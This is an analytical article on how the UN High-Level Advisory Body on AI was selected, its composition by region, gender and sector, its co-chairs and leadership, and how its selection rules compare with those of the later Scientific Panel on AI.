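# The members and co-chairs of the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI

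## How the members were chosen

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023 to make recommendations on the international governance of AI. Its 39 experts came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served as individuals, not as representatives of a state or an employer. Their terms of reference, a short founding document annexed to the Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), set two deadlines: 31 December 2023 for a first report on the options for governance, and 31 August 2024 for a second, which could include detailed recommendations for a new international agency. The Advisory Body launched the first report on 21 December 2023 with the United Nations press release *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), and the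 second on 19 September 2024, nearly three weeks late. The United Nations page *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* gives the group's lifetime as 12 months from 26 October 2023. An entry in the OECD's policy database, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025), gives the end date as October 2026, but the entry dates from July 2025, so the year must be a mistake for 2024.

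The two recommendations that progressed furthest, of the seven in the final report, were a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue between governments and other stakeholders. Heads of state committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, on 22 September 2024, three days after the report came out. According to *Governing AI for Humanity*, draft slides from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, the Compact also asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options that took the proposed global AI fund into account, and for a plan for a UN digital office. The proposals on technical standards and data produced only general calls for cooperation. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the dialogue in August 2025, and appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026. Minkara (2026), writing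 for the UN Information Center in Washington, calls the Panel "the direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation.

### From the 2020 proposal to the announcement

Guterres first proposed an advisory body in the United Nations *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* of 2020. The Roadmap listed three problems. Developing countries were largely absent from the prominent forums on AI, more than 160 sets of AI principles had no common platform, and public administrations needed more expertise. The proposed members were institutions (member states, UN entities, interested companies, universities and civil society groups), and each would presumably have picked its own delegate. The body that Guterres launched three years later kept the mix of sectors, but its members were individuals, so the UN had to choose them.

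Guterres renewed the proposal in a 2023 policy brief and promised to start work on the body by the end of that year, according to Macau Business' *UN Chief Proposes Global Digital Compact to Mitigate Risks of Digital Technologies*. In August the office of Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, opened a public call for nominations. The call, which appears on the United Nations page *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, allowed self-nomination and closed on 31 August 2023. Nominees needed leading expertise in a field relevant to AI governance or to an area where people apply AI. Present and former government experts were eligible, as were people from industry, civil society and academia.

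The UN Secretariat said it would evaluate nominees on their suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute to the body's objectives. It published no definitions or weights for these criteria. It also wanted the group as a whole to be geographically representative, interdisciplinary, and balanced by gender and age. The individual and group criteria can conflict, since a strong nominee can lose out to a weaker one from an under-represented region, and the call did not explain how the Secretariat would weigh one against the other.

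Member states received a separate call for nominations. TIME, which saw a copy, reported in September 2023 that the call contained the terms of reference, including the passage about a possible new agency. Aki Enkenberg of Finland's foreign ministry told the magazine that this was a "hasty move", because nobody had yet analysed whether existing UN bodies left a gap for an agency to fill. Gill denied that the wording biased the findings towards a new agency. The objection also matters for the choice of members, because states were nominating people for a body whose terms already included a new agency as a possible outcome.

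Accounts of who made the final choice differ slightly. Under the terms of reference, the Secretary-General selected the members based on the states' nominations and the public call. Gill described the same arrangement to TIME in more detail: the Envoy's office would draw up a shortlist with input from other UN organisations, and Guterres would choose from it. But *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* (Henshall, 2023) reports that a senior UN official told reporters on the eve of the launch that the Envoy's office had selected the group, with input from UNESCO and others. The office probably made the substantive choices and Guterres approved them, though how much he changed, if anything, is not on record.

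Guterres announced the members on 26 October 2023, eight weeks after the public call closed, and they first met the next day. In his launch remarks (*Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*), he described the group as gender-balanced, geographically diverse and spanning generations, and asked its members to consult "widely, extensively and transparently". Reporters had asked about conflicts of interest at the briefing the day before. Henshall quotes the official as answering that "impartiality will come about organically" from putting various interests on the table together. That approach relies on the members' interests balancing each other, and it gives outsiders no way to check what those interests are.

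### From "up to 32" to 39

The group grew during the selection. The terms sent to member states provided for up to 32 members, as did an early version of the UN's web page, United Nations' *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. A later copy of that page, preserved on a library blog as Stephen's Lighthouse's *UN*, provides for "up to 38 experts". The terms of reference in the final report provide for 38 members "as well as a member Secretary", for a total of 39.

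The extra seat almost certainly belonged to Gill. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists 39 people, and Gill is the only one without a country beside the name, though neither this list nor the final report labels anyone as member secretary. Gill, whose office drew up the shortlist, therefore also sat in the group. When the plan was still for 32 members, TIME asked Gill whether a body that large might be unwieldy and give the secretariat too much influence over the report. Gill replied that the secretariat would not seek to influence the findings.

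The UN did not explain why it added six ordinary seats. A plausible reason is that they made it easier to balance region, gender, age and expertise at once, but this is an inference. The change also led to inconsistent descriptions of the body's size. Two months after the UN had named 39 people, *Access Alert*, a bulletin from the consultancy Access Partnership, still gave the size as up to 32 in its summary of the interim report.

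### How many people the UN chose from

The August call drew more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, according to the Advisory Body's slides, but the UN's page about the body gives a total of more than 2,000 nominations.

No source reconciles the two figures, but Gill's interview with TIME on 30 August 2023, a day before the public call closed, comes closest. Gill said the call had brought in more than 1,600 nominations and that the total should pass 2,000 with those from member states. The lower figure would then be the final count for the public call, and the higher one would include the states' nominations. The numbers fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the lower figure counted *nominees* and the higher one *nominations*, since two nominators can put forward the same person.

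Roughly one nominee in fifty was chosen, whether the total was 1,800 or 2,000. Leaving out Gill's seat, the 38 members were 2.1 percent of 1,800 or 1.9 percent of 2,000. Both percentages are slight overestimates, since the UN gives its totals as minimums. The rate is weak evidence of quality, because nominating oneself required little more than filling in a form, and the UN has not published how many nominees met the requirement of leading expertise.

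### What the UN did not publish

The public record of the selection consists of the call for nominations, the terms of reference, the totals and the list of members with each person's post and country. The launch press release, United Nations' *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body on risks, opportunities, and international governance* (2023), covers the group's tasks and deadlines but describes its make-up only in general terms. The record contains no shortlist, scores, reasons for individual choices or breakdown of the nominees by region or sector. Without that breakdown, nobody outside the UN can tell whether a region has few members because the selectors preferred candidates from elsewhere or because few people from that region were nominated.

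These documents also don't show which members were nominated by states and which came through the public call. This caused some confusion about what membership meant. *Alondra Nelson Named to U.N. High-Level Advisory Body on AI*, an announcement from Nelson's employer, the Institute for Advanced Study, described Nelson as "the United States representative". Under the terms of reference, no member represented a country, and the list included two other Americans.

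In July 2024, Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, argued in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis that the UN works in a "secretive, opaque fashion". Alexander wrote that the Advisory Body held "seemingly perfunctory" consultations in early 2024 and then ignored most of the feedback, and that its core proposals appeared in the draft Global Digital Compact while the members were still debating them. Alexander criticized the process as a whole but was fairly positive about the membership, noting that it included AI specialists from OpenAI and Sony as well as leading academics.

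The UN's published documents don't explain why these 39 people were chosen for the High-level Advisory Body on AI. The body's final report does include its terms of reference and a dated list of more than 40 consultation events between January and May 2024, along with 19 sessions on particular topics, from agriculture to peace and security. The annex gives only the name, date and region of each event, so it cannot show whether the consultations changed any draft. A survey on AI risks also drew more than 340 expert responses. Guterres said at the launch that the body's recommendations would feed into the negotiation of the Global Digital Compact, so some overlap between the two was planned from the start.

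### The Scientific Panel's procedure

Two years later the UN chose the members of a body of nearly the same size under much more explicit rules. The General Assembly set out those rules in resolution A/RES/79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

| | Advisory Body | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | Terms of reference for a body convened by the Secretary-General | General Assembly resolution |
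| Size and term | 38 members and a member secretary; one year, extendable | 40 members; three years |
| Candidates | Over 1,800 or over 2,000 | Over 2,600 |
| Review | Envoy's office, with input from UNESCO and others | International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UN digital office, UNESCO |
| Final decision | Secretary-General | General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's list |
| Same nationality or affiliation | No limit in the terms | At most two members |
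| UN employees | No bar in the terms | Ineligible |
| Conflicts of interest | No disclosure rule in the terms | Full disclosure on nomination, continuing after appointment |

The disclosure rule covers financial, professional and personal interests that may affect a candidate's impartiality or independence. The resolution also required a published, criteria-based call. In the resulting notice, the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, the Secretariat listed the relevant fields, from machine learning methods to international law, and asked for an application form and a CV of at most three pages. The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. With 2,600 applicants for 40 places, about 1.5 percent could be selected, a slightly lower share than in 2023.

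Between the Advisory Body and the Panel, the screening changed less than the rules did. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres credits an independent review by the ITU, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO. Under the Compact, the new digital office was to absorb the Envoy's office, which had run the 2023 selection. Gill helps to coordinate the Panel's secretariat. Neither Guterres's statement nor the FAQ gives scores or reasons for individual choices, so on that point the Panel's selection is no more open than the Advisory Body's was.

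States decided publicly on the Panel's members, which was new. Guterres put forward the 40 names on 4 February 2026, according to IISD, a sustainable-development institute, and the Assembly then voted on the list as a whole. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United States had asked for the recorded vote and called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine objected to one expert, who had been nominated by Russia. Its delegate said that the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a state-owned bank, and that this raised a potential conflict of interest. The delegate spoke after the vote, when the Assembly had already appointed everyone on the list. The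 meeting still let a state abstain and put its reasons on the public record, which no stage of the 2023 procedure allowed.

The Advisory Body's membership would have been slightly different under the Panel's rules. The United Nations list has three members from the United States, one more than the UN General Assembly now allows on the Panel, and Gill would have been ineligible as a UN employee. The executives from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony could have stayed if they disclosed their interests.

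## The balance by region, gender and sector

The terms of reference set no quotas for the promised balance of gender, age, region and expertise, but outsiders can check the result against the United Nations list of 26 October 2023. The table sorts the 39 members by main post and gives the UN regional group of each member's listed country in the last column. "Western" means the Western European and Others group, which includes Israel, New Zealand and, for this count, the United States.

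| Sector | Member | Post in October 2023 | Listed country | Regional group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | Anna Abramova | Director, MGIMO University AI Centre | Russia | Eastern European |
| Academia | Paolo Benanti | Franciscan friar; lecturer, Pontifical Gregorian University | Italy | Western |
| Academia | Virginia Dignum | Professor, Umeå University | Portugal/Netherlands | Western |
| Academia | Arisa Ema | Associate professor, University of Tokyo | Japan | Asia-Pacific |
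| Academia | Wendy Hall | Professor, University of Southampton | United Kingdom | Western |
| Academia | Andreas Krause | Professor, ETH Zurich | Switzerland | Western |
| Academia | Maria Vanina Martinez Posse | Research fellow, IIIA-CSIC | Argentina | Latin American and Caribbean |
| Academia | Petri Myllymaki | Professor, University of Helsinki | Finland | Western |
| Academia | Seydina Moussa Ndiaye | Lecturer, Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University | Senegal | African |
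| Academia | Alondra Nelson | Professor, Institute for Advanced Study | United States | Western |
| Academia | Craig Ramlal | Head of control systems group, University of the West Indies | Trinidad and Tobago | Latin American and Caribbean |
| Academia | Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem | Professor, University of Pretoria | South Africa | African |
| Academia | Marietje Schaake | International policy director, Stanford Cyber Policy Center | Netherlands | Western |
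| Academia | Yi Zeng | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences | China | Asia-Pacific |
| Academia | Zhang Linghan | Professor, China University of Political Science and Law | China | Asia-Pacific |
| Government | Omar Sultan Al Olama | Minister of State for AI | United Arab Emirates | Asia-Pacific |
| Government | Latifa Al-Abdulkarim | Shura Council member; assistant professor, King Saud University | Saudi Arabia | Asia-Pacific |
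| Government | Estela Aranha | Special adviser to the justice minister | Brazil | Latin American and Caribbean |
| Government | Carme Artigas | Secretary of State for digitalisation and AI | Spain | Western |
| Government | Anna Christmann | Federal aerospace coordinator | Germany | Western |
| Government | He Ruimin | Chief AI officer | Singapore | Asia-Pacific |
| Government | Haksoo Ko | Chairman, data protection commission | South Korea | Asia-Pacific |
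| Government | Philip Thigo | Government adviser | Kenya | African |
| Government | Jimena Sofia Viveros Alvarez | Chief of staff to a Supreme Court justice | Mexico | Latin American and Caribbean |
| Business | Ian Bremmer | President, Eurasia Group | United States | Western |
| Business | Natasha Crampton | Chief responsible AI officer, Microsoft | New Zealand | Western |
| Business | Hiroaki Kitano | Chief technology officer, Sony | Japan | Asia-Pacific |
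| Business | James Manyika | Senior vice president, Google-Alphabet | Zimbabwe | African |
| Business | Mira Murati | Chief technology officer, OpenAI | Albania | Eastern European |
| Business | Nazneen Rajani | Lead researcher, Hugging Face | India | Asia-Pacific |
| Civil society | Abeba Birhane | Senior adviser, Mozilla Foundation | Ethiopia | African |
| Civil society | Nighat Dad | Executive director, Digital Rights Foundation | Pakistan | Asia-Pacific |
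| Civil society | Vilas Dhar | President, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | United States | Western |
| Civil society | Mohamed Farahat | Legal consultant; vice-chair of a North African internet governance group | Egypt | African |
| Civil society | Sharad Sharma | Co-founder, iSPIRT Foundation | India | Asia-Pacific |
| Civil society | Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder, Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Estonia | Eastern European |
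| Hard to place | Ran Balicer | Chief innovation officer, Clalit Health Services | Israel | Western |
| Hard to place | Amandeep Singh Gill | Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology | None | None |
| Hard to place | Rahaf Harfoush | Digital anthropologist | France | Western |

### Region by listed country

Of the 38 members with a listed country, 14 are in the Western group. The table below compares each group's share of the membership with its share of the 193 UN member states. It also shows a second count by place of work and the make-up of the later Scientific Panel.

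| Regional group | UN member states | Advisory Body by listed country | Advisory Body by workplace | Scientific Panel by listed country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 (28%) | 6 (16%) | 4 (11%) | 8 (20%) |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 (28%) | 11 (29%) | 10 (26%) | 10 (25%) |
| Eastern European | 23 (12%) | 3 (8%) | 2 (5%) | 3 (8%) |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 (17%) | 4 (11%) | 3 (8%) | 4 (10%) |
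| Western European and Others | 29 (15%) | 14 (37%) | 19 (50%) | 15 (38%) |

If each regional group had held seats in proportion to its number of states, the Western group would have had five or six members and Africa ten or eleven. The Western group had about two and a half times its proportional share, Africa a little over half, and Asia-Pacific almost exactly its share. The balance would be different if measured by population, because China and India together have more than a third of the world's people and had four of the 38 seats.

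The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI criticised other forums on the basis of which states had joined them. In its final report, it examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. These included 48 of the 54 African states and no Western ones. The Advisory Body's own membership was clearly broader, with 24 of its 38 members from outside the Western group. Still, nine members came from the seven countries that had joined all the initiatives. Canada was the only one of those countries without a member.

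The United Nations puts the number of countries at 33. The list does include 33, but Portugal is there only as one of Dignum's two nationalities. The other is Dutch, which Schaake also holds, so counting Dignum as Dutch gives 32. In its 2024 survey on AI risks, the Envoy's office assigned dual nationals who lived in neither of their countries to the less represented one. Under that rule, Dignum, who works in Sweden, would count as Portuguese, and the total would stay at 33.

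### Region by place of work

The list doesn't label its countries as nationalities, but Dignum's entry makes it plain that they are not always workplaces. The biographies on the UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* page point to eight members who worked outside their listed countries:

- Crampton, Manyika, Murati, Rajani and Schaake had posts at American companies or, in Schaake's case, at Stanford.
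- Dignum worked in Sweden and Martinez Posse in Barcelona.
- Birhane advised the Mozilla Foundation, an American organisation, and held an adjunct post in Ireland.

Some announcements of the appointments reflected this. Trinity College Dublin described Birhane, whom the UN listed under Ethiopia, as its adjunct assistant professor. ITWeb's *Google exec Manyika to co-chair UN's AI advisory body* (2023) calls Manyika "Zimbabwe-born".

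Crampton, Dignum and Schaake were already in the Western group. The other five move into it, which raises the Western total from 14 to 19, half of the 38. Africa loses two members, and the other three groups lose one each. The number of countries falls to 28, and the United States goes from three members to eight, or nine if Birhane counts under Mozilla. Two further cases are debatable. Tallinn's listed post is at a centre in Cambridge, but this count leaves Tallinn in Estonia because Tallinn also has investment and advisory roles there. Moving Tallinn to the Western group and adding Gill, whose office is in New York, would make the Western total 21 of 39.

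A member's listed country is a rough guide to their background, including their languages, early education and some knowledge of how a particular society might receive a technology. Their workplace is a better guide to the institutions that pay them, the laws they operate under and the colleagues whose views they hear every day, which matter a good deal for a body on AI governance. In his launch remarks, published by the UN (2023), Guterres complained that AI expertise sat in "a handful of companies and countries", and the workplace count shows how far the membership was concentrated in the same way.

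Some of these five moves are better justified than others. Martinez Posse had been a researcher and assistant professor in Argentina before moving to Spain, and Manyika earned his first degree at the University of Zimbabwe. The UN biographies of Birhane, Murati and Rajani mention no study or work in the countries listed beside their names. Moving only those three gives 17 Western members and five African ones, which is probably the fairest single estimate, though such short biographies can leave things out.

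The Advisory Body published counts by both nationality and residence for its survey of AI experts. Of the 348 respondents, 175 had a Western nationality and 198 lived in a Western country. About one in six lived outside the region of their nationality, a proportion similar to the five in 38 among the members. Of these respondents, 38 were non-Western nationals living in a Western country and 15 were Western nationals living elsewhere. All five of the members were non-Western nationals living in a Western country.

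### The Scientific Panel by origin and residence

None of the Advisory Body's 39 members sits on the Scientific Panel, according to the UN's *Panel Members* page. The Panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The Panel's regional shares, based on members' listed countries, are close to those of the Advisory Body, except that Africa has two more members and Asia-Pacific has one fewer.

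The gap between origin and workplace is wider on the Panel. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, counted eight members from Africa by origin but three by workplace, while the United States rose from two to nine. This breaks no rule, since nine people at nine American institutions can all satisfy the limits on shared nationality and affiliation. The UN General Assembly also asked for candidates from countries at "varying levels of technological development", but researchers can meet that condition even if they have left those countries.

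Critics disagree about how much this matters. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an article by a former employee of the International Atomic Energy Agency, argues that the Panel achieves inclusion "through individual mobility rather than systemic capacity". On this view, a country appears to have a voice even though its universities and laboratories have none. Kherroubi Garcia accepts that the Panel leans towards the Global North, but thinks that members who moved abroad still bring the perspective of the place they left and that experience of two countries can improve their work.

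Envoy's argument about institutions also applies to the Advisory Body, and it is stronger than the article's figures. The article counts more than two thirds of the Panel's members as from the Global North by origin or dual nationality. The UN's page lists 18 members from the Western and Eastern European groups, and adding those from Japan, South Korea and Singapore makes 21, or just over half. For the claim to be true, at least six more members would need a second, northern nationality, and the article names none.

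### Countries without a member

Indonesia, Nigeria and Bangladesh, three of the ten most populous countries, had nobody on the Advisory Body. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country with a member, and Central Asia and the Pacific islands had none. Two members, Birhane and Ndiaye, came from countries that the UN classes as least developed, and only Ndiaye worked in one.

Some of these places were included through consultations instead. The Advisory Body's list of events for 2024 includes a meeting of Southeast Asian digital officials in January and a session on Kazakhstan in May. Being consulted is a weaker form of participation than having a seat, because the people consulted don't draft or approve the text.

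Fifteen countries without a member on the Advisory Body have one on the Panel, including Canada, Nigeria, the Philippines and Australia. Eleven countries, including Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the Netherlands, had a member on the Advisory Body but have none on the Panel. Indonesia and Bangladesh are missing from both. With about 40 seats for 193 states, most countries will always be absent, so one country's absence means little. The absence of a whole region, such as Central Asia, is harder to explain by the limited number of seats.

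### Gender and age

The Advisory Body had 20 women and 19 men, or 20 and 18 without Gill. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) also reports that 51 percent of the members were women, though it wrongly attributes the membership to UNESCO. The researchers were looking for a list of influential people whose views on AI they could compare with the American public's. They also profiled TIME magazine's list of 100 influential people in AI, which was 39 percent women, and an OECD working party of only 14 people, which was 57 percent women. The Scientific Panel has 19 women and 21 men, according to the United Nations.

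The body had gender parity overall, but the balance was less even within some regions and sectors. Eight of the 14 Western members were women, compared with two of the six African members, Birhane and Ruttkamp-Bloem. Of the four members who worked in Africa, one was a woman. Women held nine of the 15 academic seats and two of the six in civil society. These groups are too small to show that the selectors had a preference.

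There is much less information about the members' ages. The UN's list and biographies do not include birth dates. Moreira and colleagues put 41 percent of the members, about 16 people, between 35 and 44, and describe the body as heavily skewed towards that age band. But 40 percent of the people on TIME's list were in the same band, so the concentration was hardly unusual. Moreira and colleagues report no other age bands for the Advisory Body, so it is unclear whether any members were under 35 or over 65.

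Career dates in the UN biographies give some support to Guterres's claim that the group spanned generations. Kitano won a major AI research prize in 1993, Christmann and Benanti finished their doctorates in 2011 and 2012, and Viveros was still completing one. No member held a post representing young people.

### Sector

Counted by their main post, 15 members were academics, nine worked in government, parliament or the courts, six in business, and six in civil society or philanthropy. The other three were Balicer, an executive at Israel's largest healthcare organisation and a tenured professor; Harfoush, an author who ran an institute on digital culture and had a visiting fellowship at Oxford; and Gill, a UN official.

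Many of the others had second roles, so the totals depend on which role is counted. The next table shows how much each total can change if people are counted by their second role instead.

| Sector | By main post | Range | Could leave | Could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 15 | 13–19 | Ndiaye, Schaake | Al-Abdulkarim, Balicer, Birhane, Ko |
| Government | 9 | 7–12 | Al-Abdulkarim, Ko | Gill, Ndiaye, Schaake |
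| Business | 6 | 6–8 | None | Sharma, Tallinn |
| Civil society | 6 | 3–7 | Birhane, Sharma, Tallinn | Harfoush |

Al-Abdulkarim taught computer science while serving on the Saudi Shura Council, and Ko was on leave from a law professorship. Ndiaye helped Senegal's ministry of higher education, and Schaake advised a vice-president of the European Commission. Sharma and Tallinn were both active investors in start-ups. Academia is the largest sector whichever of these members' roles are counted. The civil society total is the least certain, because half of the members in it could be counted in another sector.

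Moreira and colleagues report that 41 percent of members came from academia, 31 percent from government and 7 percent from industry, and conclude that the body underrepresented industry leaders. Their academia and government figures are within the ranges above. The industry figure is hard to reconcile with the list, because 7 percent of 39 members is about three people, and the list has four from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony alone.

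The counts by region and by sector also affect each other most in the business seats. The six business members came from Albania, India, Japan, New Zealand, the United States and Zimbabwe, but five worked for American companies and the sixth for Sony. No member held a post at a Chinese company or at one based in a developing country. The Scientific Panel has some of that experience, since its members include the founder of Alibaba Cloud and a managing director at Russia's Sberbank.

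By contrast, seven of the nine government seats went to people from outside the Western group, and none went to an official of the American or Chinese government. The sector labels understate official ties. Yi Zeng, Ema and Abramova are counted here as academics, but Yi Zeng sat on China's national committee for AI governance, Ema on the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council, and Abramova on Russia's commission for UNESCO.

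Civil society groups had worried about their share of the seats before Guterres chose anyone. In a letter to the United Nations, 28 organisations, including Access Now and ARTICLE 19, objected that three weeks was too short for them to agree on joint candidates. They argued that choosing candidates jointly was necessary for a balance of gender, age and region. They also noted that the call for nominations said only that civil society "may" be included. They asked the UN to allow six more weeks, publish its criteria and guarantee seats for civil society, but the UN kept to its deadline.

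Six members came from civil society, but only two of them, Dad and Farahat, worked mainly on digital and human rights, the field of most of the signatories. None of the 28 signatories had staff on the Advisory Body, though two members had looser links to them. Schaake sat on an advisory board at Access Now, and Farahat had co-written a report with the Paradigm Initiative.

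## The co-chairs and the leadership of the body

The terms of reference provided for two co-chairs and an Executive Committee but did not specify who would choose them. The list that the United Nations published on 26 October 2023 does not identify any co-chairs. A day later, SiliconANGLE's *UN forms AI advisory board* (2023) named James Manyika of Google among the executives in the group without mentioning a leading role. Sumability's *U.N. Launches New Advisory Body to Guide AI Governance* (2023) says the co-chairs were still "to be selected", but it is a machine-written digest of launch coverage and therefore weak evidence. By 31 October, ETCentric's *Google, Microsoft, Sony Tapped for UN AI Governance Board* (2023) had named Manyika and Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, as the co-chairs.

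The UN therefore probably named the co-chairs between 27 and 31 October, at or just after the members' first meeting, held online on the 27th. ITWeb wrote that the UN had "appointed" Manyika, which suggests that Guterres or the Envoy's office chose the co-chairs rather than the members electing them, but one word in a news report is not conclusive.

### Carme Artigas

Artigas trained as a chemical engineer and spent most of her career in business. She co-founded Synergic Partners, a big data company that Telefónica bought in 2015, and held senior posts at Procter & Gamble, Ericsson and the City of Barcelona, according to ADIA Lab's *Carme Artigas*. In 2020 she became the first person to hold the Spanish post. UN News' *The UN’s role in setting international rules on AI* credits her with introducing Spain's national AI strategy and its Charter of Digital Rights.

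Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2023, so Spanish officials negotiated the EU AI Act with the European Parliament on behalf of the member states. Manyika later said Artigas had been leading those negotiations. The two sides reached a provisional deal late on 8 December, the second day of the Advisory Body's first in-person meeting in New York.

*Real Decreto 1223/2023, de 27 de diciembre* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023), a royal decree proposed by the digital minister, José Luis Escrivá, removed Artigas from her government post two months after the Advisory Body's launch and six days after its interim report. The decree includes thanks for her services but no reason for her removal. She could stay on as co-chair because members served in a personal capacity, and she did. As a result, neither co-chair held government office for about ten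 of the body's twelve months.

Artigas has since been a senior fellow at the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard's Kennedy School, according to Santander's *Carme Artigas*. While the body was preparing its final report, she said in Notícias ao Minuto's *UN advisory board report on AI due by mid-July* that the proposals were "very feasible" and that the hard part would be convincing everyone. She singled out a global fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity. The fund became one of the report's seven recommendations, but states did not commit to it in the Global Digital Compact.

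### James Manyika

Manyika was Google's senior vice president for research, technology and society. His UN biography also lists him as chair and director emeritus of the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's economic research arm, and as a former vice-chair of President Obama's Global Development Council. His Oxford doctorate and master's degrees focused on AI, robotics, mathematics and computer science.

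Manyika was also vice-chair of the US National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress established to advise the president. The final report's list of consultations includes a presentation to that committee on 2 May 2024 by the Advisory Body, which he co-chaired.

In January 2024, Manyika described the body's work to reporters at Davos, in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*. Artigas could not attend. Manyika said that, by one count, the members had held 400 meetings in just over two months, mostly among themselves. Slides from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI report more than 40 working group meetings. Four hundred meetings would be about seven a day between the launch and the interim report, so that figure, if correct, must include many informal calls.

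Manyika described three disagreements:

- Members from the Global South tended to be optimistic about AI but worried about exclusion from it.
- Some members wanted to concentrate on present harms and others on long-term risks, though he said this argument did not last long.
- Some wanted to propose a particular kind of institution at once, while others wanted to settle first what it would have to do.

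The second group won the last argument, and the interim report set out functions without proposing an institution to carry them out. Manyika added that most members doubted they could simply copy an existing body such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Manyika, a Google executive, also told the reporters that voluntary commitments by companies were "not enough".

He expected the Advisory Body to hold consultation meetings in Geneva, Singapore and East Africa, most likely Kenya. The first two took place. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2025), the annual report of the UN fund that supported the body, counts three in-person meetings, in New York, Geneva and Singapore. The final report lists two consultations for Africa but does not identify either as a meeting in Kenya. The lack of an in-person meeting in East Africa was a loss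 because few of the body's members worked in Africa.

Since the final report, Manyika has stayed at Google, and much of his public comment has been about access to AI. In Semafor's *Global South risks becoming victim to ‘AI divide’* (2024), he warned that the existing digital divide could turn into an AI divide. In *Turning AI’s Opportunity into Reality for Africa* (2025), he called missing out on AI's benefits the greatest risk for the continent. He had stressed a similar idea at Davos, using the Advisory Body's term "missed uses". Developing countries have good reasons to share this concern, but it also suits Google, which sells AI.

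### The co-chairs' joint article

Artigas and Manyika published an article about the final report on 23 September 2024, four days after the report was released. Project Syndicate's page *James Manyika* lists the article under a shorter title, and The Strategist has the full text under the title *Unlocking AI’s potential for all through global collaboration*.

Artigas and Manyika compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, and argue that its benefits will reach everyone only if more countries take part in governing it. Experts disagree fiercely about where the technology is going. The co-chairs therefore favor adaptable rules and would start with a scientific panel, whose annual report would separate what experts agree on from questions that need more research. A global fund and a capacity network would then help countries get computing power, data and skilled people. A standards exchange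 and a policy forum would bring national approaches closer together, and a small office reporting to the Secretary-General would connect these parts.

The article is much gentler towards companies than the report it summarises. In the report, the advisory body warned against leaving the technology to "the whims of markets alone" and complained that compliance often depends on voluntary action. The co-chairs mentioned neither point. Another member, Nazneen Rajani, wrote about the same report in *Fortune* under a headline about Big Tech and rich nations hijacking AI development. The co-chairs' milder tone may reflect their need to speak for the whole group, but readers worried about Manyika's employer would notice the omissions.

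Three days later, both signed the Manhattan Declaration, a ten-point statement on the scientific understanding of AI. The declaration had 21 signatories, including Alondra Nelson, another member of the Advisory Body, according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a global public good*.

### The Executive Committee and the co-rapporteurs

The terms of reference required the Executive Committee to include all stakeholder groups, which for this body meant governments, the private sector, civil society and academia. Neither the interim nor the final report identifies the committee's members. In *What Global AI Governance Must Do* (2023), published the day the interim report came out, Bremmer, Artigas, Manyika and Stanford's Marietje Schaake wrote that they served "as the Advisory Body's Executive Committee". Their wording implies that the committee had no other members,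 although the note under the article calls them only "members" of it.

If these four were the whole committee, it barely met the requirement. Artigas came from government, Manyika and Ian Bremmer from business, and Schaake from a university. None had their main post in civil society, though Schaake sat on the advisory boards of several non-profit organisations. After Artigas left office six days later, the committee had no full-time government official either. It was also less geographically diverse than the body it led, because all four worked in Europe or the United States and only Manyika was listed under a country outside the Western group.

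Bremmer and Schaake are "co-rapporteurs" in the final report, a title that appears in neither the terms of reference nor the interim report's list of members. A rapporteur usually drafts or presents a group's findings. The final report doesn't define the job, so it is hard to tell how much of the text Bremmer and Schaake wrote and how much the secretariat wrote.

### The working groups, the secretariat and Gill

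According to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Interim Report* (2023), the members worked in five groups: opportunities and enablers, risks and challenges, interoperability, alignment with norms and values, and international institutions. They also considered ten cross-cutting issues, such as gender, open-source software and the future of work. The report does not show who sat in which group, so outsiders can't check, for instance, whether company executives helped write the passages on compliance and enforcement.

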